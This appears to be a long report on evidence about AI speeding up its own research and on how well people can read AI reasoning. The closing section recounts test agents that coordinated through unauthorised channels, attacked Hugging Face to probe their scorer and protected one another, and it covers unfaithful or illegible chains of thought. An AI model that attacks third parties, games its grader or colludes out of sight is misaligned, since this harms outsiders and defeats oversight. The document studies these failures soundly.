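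The evidence on tasks that are hard to automate is mostly theoretical. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system whose cost comes from two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If the two cost the same and AI makes one free, the total cost only halves. Similarly, a program that already uses half a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which AI quickly uses up the improvements it is good at finding and progress then slows until it learns to find others. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

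They also found no direct evidence on how far long training runs would limit progress. Developers can avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* suggests that more efficient algorithms could also keep shortening training runs and experiments. But a company that uses an efficiency gain to save time can't also use it to train a better model. In one small early example, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, cut the training time of language models by 1%.

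### What laboratories could measure

Measuring how fast efficiency is rising inside the leading laboratories would be most useful. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

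Laboratories could report how much compute they need each year to reach the same scores on the same tests. They would have to report compute for training and for running models separately, because reducing the compute needed to run a model directly allows more automated researchers, whereas reducing the compute needed to train one mostly allows better ones. Repeating the measurements with small, medium and very large models would show how much of the progress depends on scale. Outsiders can't do this well, since even their estimates of the compute used to train models released after 2024 are uncertain.

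A high rate of efficiency progress wouldn't show that *r* is above 1, because the effort behind it might be growing even faster. Burtsev makes a similar point, that adding compute or staff can make progress fast without making it self-amplifying. Laboratories would therefore also have to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these. The breakdown matters because counting compute for experiments as research effort, using Ho and Whitfill's figures, would have lowered Tadepalli's efficiency return from 1.07 to about 0.8.

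Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring how well labour substitutes for compute by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. This would be expensive with human researchers, but a laboratory could vary the amount of AI labour instead. A cheaper but weaker method is to ask research managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

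Compute would be a weak constraint on that kind of research if doubling AI labour alone helped almost as much as doubling both labour and compute. If doubling labour alone hardly helped, a much larger automated workforce would spend most of its time waiting for experiments. The trial would have to cover improvements to the largest models, because Whitfill and Wu's two results rest on different assumptions about whether research on those models needs experiments of nearly the same size.

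## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, investigating whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is probably the most direct outside evidence so far on this question, although Anthropic removed most of the supporting detail before publication.

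METR's small team reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR's own list of what it saw, reproduced in thezvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also includes records of algorithmic efficiency and of spending on AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own). METR didn't try the unreleased models itself, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that it never asked to.

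Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In the summary thezvi quotes, METR adds that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. A year of work would then bring as much progress as about 16 months or three years, respectively, at the old pace.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose any removals. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how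 to go faster, and he accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions that Anthropic was about to go public. A company in that position may want to look fast to investors and careful to regulators, so it is hard to guess what the missing evidence would show.

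### How METR measured the pace

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of comments on METR's chart, gives the newer trend as about 29 points a year, which implies that the older one was about 15 points a year.

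Such an index has to put easy and hard tests on one scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows how this works for an index of mathematics tests. It assumes that a model of ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with

Probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and a model two units better succeeds 88% of the time. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

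New models solve nearly all the older tests, so their scores depend mostly on a few hard ones. If the index understates or overstates how hard those tests are, it also understates or overstates how much the newest models have improved.

Brinsa points out that METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark data are therefore compatible with almost no acceleration, although METR also relied on evidence that isn't public.

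Lorica reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. One possible reason is that Anthropic improved unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make its later progress look more dramatic. A company that is catching up can double its own pace without the whole field moving twice as fast. The growth claim depends more on the pace of the best models from any company than on how one company compares with its own past.

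The data from public models alone, thezvi concedes, can be explained as a single jump with Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was using internally by April, and no other change in pace. The newer unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible because they kept improving at the faster rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026.

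Estimates of the speedup rose during the autumn. In September, Anthropic put it at 1.5 or more in the documentation for its model Opus 5.5. It later gave 1.7 for Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. The estimates are still fragile, since adding a few models changes them this much, though so far they have only risen.

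A jump and a faster trend could both be real. When dprkay allowed for a one-time jump at Mythos, the later trend was 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. Allowing another ten weeks for researchers to benefit from the new model raised this to 1.69. In dprkay's view, Anthropic is probably improving its models twice as fast now but was closer to 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026. With so few models, several different trend lines could fit the data.

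### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present speedup, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR didn't think these could explain why it has lasted so long.

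The 80% figure is a judgement, and Anthropic's own staff don't agree on how much AI contributes. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. dprkay also found a researcher in METR's report who favoured a specific explanation other than AI, but Anthropic had redacted it.

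METR's interviews suggest that AI mostly helps people do research rather than doing it alone. According to McCandlish's summary, METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. But staff described early signs of AI working more autonomously in some parts of training. This fits what Ball called weak recursion, in which AI is a key input to its own development.

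Ball's alternative explanation, that companies are using more compute to run models for research, remains possible because METR ruled out only training compute. According to dprkay, OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile of AI use were using about $7,500 worth a day by mid-August 2026, a figure that had doubled in five weeks. dprkay thinks OpenAI can afford only a few more doublings, even if its true cost is a tenth of the list price.

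The money for this has been growing too. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute to improve them. This feedback loop depends on customers and chip factories, so a speedup that depends on buying more AI labour may end when spending stops growing, as Ball expects.

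### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic intends to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development, by the time AI speeds up its research by a set amount. Rodriguez describes that amount as enough for the company to make two years of progress in one.

In its public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa, a private version of the report was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just below 2 for the speedup factor, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

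METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had by 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Readers of the public report in August could not tell how close Anthropic's own estimate was to that threshold.

METR's later figures are also inconclusive. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then other causes raised the pace to 1.2 times its old level, and AI multiplied that by about 1.7. This is less than 2, but AI was already helping a little during the earlier period, so a comparison with no AI at all would give a higher number. The margin of error is also much larger than the gap between 1.7 and 2. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought after reading her colleagues' report that Anthropic had crossed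 its threshold.

### Why staff feel much faster than the company is

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work in October, double what they had reported a few months earlier with another model, Mythos 5. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with emoji reactions and probably without much thought.

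But even if the answer of 12 is accurate, the overall pace may only have doubled. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at 55% of a 100-day project and no faster at the rest, the project takes about 50 days. An experiment that now takes an hour to write may still need a week to run and may not work.

Surveys also need to define "faster". A reported fourfold productivity gain at Anthropic attracted attention in April 2026. Redwood Research's blog post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one straightforward meaning, which is that Anthropic would do as well without AI as with it if each technical employee could fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into every hour. The post considers a gain of that size very unlikely.

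METR (2026) had similar doubts about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the survey provided little information about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also found that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

Anthropic's figures are more objective but also hard to interpret. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code a day by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

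Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, the figure still implies, under all standard economic models, that coding agents alone more than double what a researcher can achieve. In one common kind of model, research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to some power, which reflects how important code is. If that power is a third, eight times as much code doubles output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. The assumption about quality seems the weakest, because people who can get code with almost no effort will probably ask for a lot of code that they wouldn't have bothered to write.

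Tom's Hardware reports two other measurements by Anthropic. The company regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. These self-reported, unaudited results are good evidence that the models became much better at programming, but they don't show how much faster Anthropic produces better models.

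In September 2026, Anthropic also said that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The share of work that AI leads can grow faster than AI's effect on progress if companies hand over the easier work first.

### Other reasons to doubt the acceleration

AI progress has sped up before, for reasons that had little to do with automated research. In April 2026, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of progress it examined: its general index, METR's time horizon and its index of mathematics tests. The acceleration came with reasoning models, which companies train with much more reinforcement learning and which write out a chain of thought before they answer. These models made a one-time jump and have since improved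 two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

Reasoning models first appeared in 2024, when AI was contributing little to AI research. A human discovery can therefore speed up progress for a year or more without any feedback loop. METR's finding is about a later acceleration, but a second discovery, perhaps one that Anthropic redacted, could have had a similar effect.

Epoch's fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In WeirdML, models write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests companies haven't concentrated on this sort of task. However, Epoch had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers and reward a model for the right ones.

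METR's estimate has the same weakness, and METR acknowledges it. Passing a test is also a lower standard than doing useful work. In a March 2026 study summarised in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers said they would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a standard benchmark's automated tests. If AI is improving twice as fast at work with clear answers but only slightly faster at deciding which experiments to run, its effect on research will eventually depend on the slower improvement.

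The technology writer Ramez Naam made a related argument in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* in September 2026. He read the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat, which is a good reason not to assume that every rise in test scores brings an equal rise in research ability. But his evidence concerns OpenAI, and he wrote before METR published its data on Anthropic's internal models.

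Mythos Preview might also have been an unusual case. According to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, leaked information suggested that it belonged to a new class of larger models. If Anthropic used more compute than its usual trend would predict, later models could fall back to a slower pace. The same post suggests that Anthropic may optimise more for the tests it uses internally, which would make its scores look better than an independent evaluator's.

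METR's results make it less likely that a temporary jump is the whole explanation, because the later models kept improving quickly and training compute wasn't growing faster than before. The results help less with the second point, because METR used Anthropic's own index. Checking that index would require independent scores for models that nobody outside Anthropic can run.

### Why a doubled pace doesn't settle the value of *r*

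Even if METR is right and AI has caused most of a twofold acceleration, progress could keep speeding up or start slowing down, because we can't infer from the acceleration so far whether *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1.

As in the 100-day project, research speeds up whenever AI takes over more of the work, whatever the value of *r*. Once AI does all of the work, that source of acceleration ends, and whether progress keeps speeding up depends on *r*.

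Imagine that AI now does all the research on fixed hardware, and that algorithmic efficiency doubles in the first three months, compared with every six months before. With λ at 0.6, as in the earlier table, the next year could go in either of these ways:

| | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings after 6 months | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Doublings after 12 months | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| Time for the fifth doubling | 1.7 months | 5.2 months |

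The old pace would have produced two doublings in the year. Both cases therefore look like a dramatic acceleration at first, even though one is already slowing down.

If each doubling adds 4.5 points to the Epoch index, the figure Cunningham and colleagues used, the two cases differ by only about 1.3 points after six months. That is less than the 1.6 to 1.7 points between some pairs of Anthropic models in METR's chart, and dprkay thinks each pair consists of two versions of the same underlying model. After a year, the gap is about 8.5 points, which should be much easier to see.

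Fitting curves to past progress doesn't help much either. Epoch AI tried eight kinds of curve, including a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to earlier results and tested how well the curve predicted later ones. For the three measures that had accelerated, two straight lines worked best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. But several curves that bend upwards, including the hyperbola, also fit the same few years of data reasonably well, so Epoch couldn't say precisely how progress was growing. Two straight lines would mean that progress had moved to a faster but steady pace, while a hyperbola would mean that it would keep accelerating.

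METR found no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. It said that it wasn't confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis. The absence of an obvious bottleneck makes further acceleration more likely, but it doesn't show that *r* is above 1, because ideas can gradually become harder to find even without such a bottleneck.

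A second assessment in late 2027 would be more informative than the first if METR also recorded how much Anthropic had increased its staff and its spending on AI agents. If the pace had doubled again while staff and compute stayed roughly constant, that would be strong evidence of a self-sustaining loop, at least for now. If the same doubling had required ten times as much compute for Anthropic's agents, the evidence would be much weaker.

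The best time to estimate *r* would be after AI's share of the work had stopped rising. If progress then kept accelerating with fixed resources, the cause could not be AI taking over more human tasks, so *r* would probably be above 1. If progress slowed, *r* would probably be below 1. But people would get this evidence only after most of the automation had happened, which is late to help them decide whether to automate.

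Researchers can also count discoveries, as Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush did in an August 2026 study for METR, using public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. A count doesn't depend on how an index spaces its tests, but discoveries vary greatly in importance, and companies may keep the ones most relevant to AI research secret.

### How forecasters responded

Some forecasters had expected a much smaller acceleration. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Rodriguez writes that the report changed the minds of some experts who had thought AI-driven acceleration was further off.

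thezvi made only minor changes, having already expected rapid acceleration. In thezvi's opinion, AI is several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years. A simple extrapolation would put AI that can develop its successors without people less than a year away. thezvi acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that research could run into bottlenecks.

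In remarks quoted by thezvi, Benjamin Todd extends the trend in Anthropic's figures on how much work Claude leads. If the trend continued, he says, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, and nearly full automation would be plausible by the end of that year. The trend is only a few months old, though, and the last part of the work may be much harder to automate than the first. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

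In February 2026, before any of this evidence was available, Kwa used a simple model with eight parameters to predict that AI would do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032, much later than the other forecasts. None of these dates is by itself a forecast of an intelligence explosion, because progress could still slow after full automation if *r* is below 1.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow well before full automation. It found that the time horizon of AI systems was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Companies could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it used only a small part of their compute, but once it used a large part, it could grow only about as fast as their total compute. The post predicted that this limit would return growth to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's internal models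 had shown no such slowdown by October 2026.

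## How well people can read and anticipate the reasoning of present systems

People have had ten years to study superhuman play at Go, so the game is a good test of whether better-than-human reasoning is opaque in practice. Vingean uncertainty and Yampolskiy's proof are about predicting a smarter agent's actions, and they leave open how much people can work out by studying those actions afterwards or by looking inside the machine.

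### Ten years with move 37

In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit" on move 37. Players commonly use this move to press on an opponent's stone from diagonally above, but normally closer to the edge of the board. According to a forum discussion, *What was so great about Move 37*, the commentators first suspected a misclick, then said they didn't understand the move, then that it was the kind of move experts consider bad, and finally that there might be something in it. *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* quotes one of AlphaGo's makers as having said that they had no idea which moves the program would choose.

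DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that a stone AlphaGo had played about a hundred moves earlier turned out to be in exactly the right place for it to win. But once people know who won, they can find a reason for almost any move the winner made. Players give better evidence that they understand AlphaGo's moves if they can use what they have learned in their own games.

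Go players have partly managed to understand the reasoning of AI programs. In Lantz's *Go lives*, a 2026 interview, the Go teacher Nate Morse says players first expected to copy the new opening patterns that the programs had found. Instead, they learned a general principle that a person can state in one sentence, which is that a player can abandon almost any standard sequence early if something elsewhere on the board matters more.

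Other knowledge hasn't transferred from Go programs to human players. Morse thinks Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, can calculate ahead at least as well as KataGo, a leading free program. But Shin may see that two lines of play both leave him winning by seven to nine points without being able to tell which is better. KataGo judges such positions far more accurately, using a network that Morse calls a sort of black box. Players can get its estimate for any position, but not the reasons for it.

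Shin played three games against KataGo in 2026 with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points at the start, and won two. In the second game, KataGo chose a long, complicated corner sequence that would be very hard for someone who had never seen it, but Shin had memorised the answers by studying with KataGo. The program has no information about what its opponent has studied, so Shin benefited from knowing something about how it works as well as from his skill at Go.

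KataGo ran without its special settings for handicap games, so the result may overstate Shin's strength. Still, the best human can apparently compete with a top program if he gets a little more than one extra move. Go is therefore good evidence of how well experts understand a system somewhat better than they are, but much weaker evidence of how well people would understand a machine as far ahead of them as they are ahead of chimpanzees.

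### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still detect many human chess concepts in its internal activity. This supports the idea that different minds facing the same problem will reach some of the same solutions.

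Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for the concepts that people don't share. When AlphaZero considers a position, its network turns the board into a long list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a list of weights, *v*, and multiplied the two lists together to measure how strongly the concept was present. They then compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected, and searched for weights that satisfied

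v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at every step, while keeping as many of the weights as possible at zero. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

This produced many candidate concepts. The researchers kept a concept only if examples of it helped improve another AI program that hadn't already learned it, and only if it contained information from AlphaZero's games that was missing from human games.

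In one chess position, most players would capture a pawn with a rook and keep attacking the enemy king. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives the opponent time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps the advantage. Schut and colleagues found the concepts behind such moves hard to name without oversimplifying, so they taught the concepts by example.

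Their pupils were four leading grandmasters, who included current and former world champions. Each worked through 36 to 48 puzzles in three phases. They first tried some puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues gave these scores in a 2023 preprint of the study:

| | Matched AlphaZero before | Matched AlphaZero after |
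|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster 1 | 0% | 42% |
| Grandmaster 2 | 33% | 58% |
| Grandmaster 3 | 25% | 42% |
| Grandmaster 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages are consistent with three of the players having been given 12 puzzles per phase and the fourth 16. If those counts are right, the four together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. That is a large improvement for people who had already spent their lives on chess, although they failed to learn one of the concepts.

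The study was small, and all four grandmasters received the teaching, so some of the gain could have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle. A bigger limitation is that Schut and colleagues had discarded any concept that failed their test of teachability. They showed that some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar knowledge is teachable, but we can't tell from this how much of the rest is.

### Weaknesses that strong human players don't have

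A program can play at a superhuman level for years without people noticing a basic gap in its understanding. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The opponents don't play Go well, but they win because KataGo makes serious blunders against play that a human novice would see through. Other superhuman Go programs had the same weakness, and it remained after further training meant to remove it.

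KataGo's losses count against the idea that the winner is easier to predict than the moves. A spectator who knew only that KataGo was stronger than any human would have bet heavily on it and lost. Ratings come from games against ordinary opponents, so they support confident predictions only about games against similar opponents.

People had watched the Go program KataGo make thousands of sensible moves and reasonably concluded that it understood the game much as they did. They were mostly right, but it had a weakness that made it lose almost every game against opponents who exploited it. People had failed to anticipate this weakness more than they had failed to understand it. Once Wang and colleagues found it, people could make sense of it, and human experts could exploit it without help from a computer.

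### A model's account of its own arithmetic

Unlike a Go program, a language model can answer questions about how it reached a conclusion, but the answer may be wrong. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total, while another used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit must be 5. Combining the two gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model instead described the method taught in school, adding the last digits and carrying the one.

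That method works, but the model hadn't used it. It had probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but learned to add by whatever method got the sums right in training. We needn't suppose it was trying to deceive anyone, but a person who believed the explanation could still be wrong about when the model would make mistakes.

The researchers found the network's real method by examining its internal activity, which shows that people can sometimes learn how a network reached an answer even when its own explanation is false. But they said their technique gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse.

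### What written reasoning leaves out

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it is more likely to be faithful than an explanation that comes afterwards. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether chains of thought are faithful in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought would have mentioned the hint.

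Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in 39%. Both mentioned it less often on harder questions. Additional training that rewarded correct answers made Claude's reasoning more faithful at first, but the faithfulness rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

At rates like these, a reader learns very little from the absence of a suspicious remark. Suppose a hint influences half of a model's answers, and the model mentions it in 25% of those cases and never otherwise. If the reader sees no mention of the hint, the probability that it influenced the answer is

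(0.5 × 0.75) ÷ (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) = 43%

The reader started at 50%, so reading the whole chain of thought hardly helped. If the model had mentioned hints 95% of the time when it used them, finding no mention would have lowered the probability that it used one to about 5%.

These experiments may understate how useful written reasoning is, because a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. METR repeated the test in 2025 with hints so complicated that models had to work through them in writing, and found that the models' use of the hints was then nearly always visible. A reader may therefore miss a simple influence but still catch a long calculation. This is reassuring only while models have to write out long calculations, which more capable models may not need to do.

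OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the reasoning of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's Astra model uses looped transformers, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). A looped transformer runs its internal activity through the same layers several times, so it can do more work before writing the next word. Several safety experts told Fortune they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

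### When the text stops making sense

Reasoning can also be hard to read because the words stop making sense. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose examined 14 reasoning models. Most of them, though not the Claude models, sometimes produced chains of thought that neither people nor other AI models could follow, and then gave a clear final answer. Reasoning became less legible on harder questions, where readers most need to follow it.

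It isn't clear whether the illegible text helps the model reach its answers. When Jose made a model answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that it had been relying on the rest. Yet when the model attempted the same question many times, its less legible attempts were no more likely to be correct. Some of the text may be a harmless by-product of training. Rewarding a model only for its final answer doesn't train it to keep its reasoning legible, so illegible reasoning isn't necessarily a sign of ideas beyond human understanding.

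Claude's record suggests that developers can avoid at least some of this. But training a model only to write neatly might produce neat explanations that leave out what mattered.

### Reading the network instead of its text

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) is the most ambitious recent attempt to read a model's unwritten reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal activity that makes a model ready to say a particular word, whether or not the model says it.

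They call their tool the Jacobian lens. It measures how a tiny change in the activity at one layer of the network would alter the activity at the final layer, both at the current word and at later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts to get a matrix, *J*, for each layer. The averaging separates the words a model is generally ready to say from those it happens to be about to say in one context. If *h* is the activity at that layer, the lens gives

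Word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

*W* is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final activity into a score for each possible next word. The functions "norm" and "softmax" rescale the numbers so the result ranks the whole vocabulary, and a researcher reads the top few words.

For example, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. While it wrote out the numbers, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the request nor the answer. In other cases, the lens showed that a model had detected a bug in some code or identified a protein's function from its sequence.

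The researchers also tested whether the model uses this activity. When they suppressed it, the model could still write fluently and make sense of its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. This is encouraging because it means at least some difficult reasoning passes through a part of the network that people can partly read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this part to the thoughts a person can describe, such as a plan to go shopping, as opposed to the brain activity that adjusts posture without the person noticing.

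Gurnee and colleagues say that most of what goes on in the network lies outside this readable part, and they believe the lens captures the underlying structure only approximately. The lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. Outsiders can try the method, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model.

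The lens's vocabulary may be the most serious limit on using it to read a superhuman system. Grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's concepts by example, though nobody had a good name for them. If a language model formed a concept that people had no word for, the lens might show a few loosely related words or nothing useful, and a reader could easily mistake the related words for the thought itself.

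### The motive behind the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 had begun to communicate. OpenAI hadn't foreseen this, and the failure gave investigators a chance to read the reasoning of hundreds of the agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined why the agents did this.

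In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, lists five things she had been very wrong about. One was her assumption, the obvious one, that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tasks. Others were the scale of the attack and the agents' willingness to take risks for one another.

The agents already had a way to produce the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they believed the automatic scorer would reject a correct answer obtained in the wrong way. Most therefore wanted to find out how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't set up any check on how answers were obtained.

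METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents (an agent could have several motives). Finding out about the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions or records for about 30.

Someone who knew that the agents were trying to get a passing score could have predicted that those with impossible tasks might cheat. Predicting this particular attack would also have required knowing the agents' false beliefs about the scorer. Yudkowsky's passenger can predict that he will reach the airport because he and his friend agree about where it is. An observer who knows an agent's goal but not its mistaken beliefs may be badly wrong about the outcome.

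The attack came with some warning. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. A record of past behaviour can help people anticipate actions they could not have predicted from the instructions they gave.

Much of the agents' reasoning was clipped but understandable. One agent, considering whether to risk its own task for the sake of the others, wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." METR couldn't determine what some other passages meant.

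This reconstruction rests on much better evidence than a single model's account of itself. Chains of thought can be unfaithful, but the investigators could compare the agents' private reasoning with their messages to each other and with what they did next. Agents that already had an answer kept working on the scorer, which fits the motive they gave.

Three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had to leave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and METR couldn't rule out that the agents had deliberately misled them. METR also didn't have time to check the counts of motives carefully. The broad account still seems fairly solid because several kinds of records support it,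 but the exact numbers are less reliable.

Knowing the agents' motive also doesn't explain why training produced agents that would act on it. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a full inquiry should cover whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and that this could take weeks or months. Without an answer, developers can't be confident that their next model will lack the same tendency.

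### What AI researchers expected

Many AI researchers were pessimistic about explanations even before most of these results. In the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 912 of them estimated how likely it was that users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. "True reasons" meant that the AI correctly explains its internal decision-making in a way people can understand. The median answer was "unlikely" (10–40%), and only 20% of respondents put the probability above 50%.

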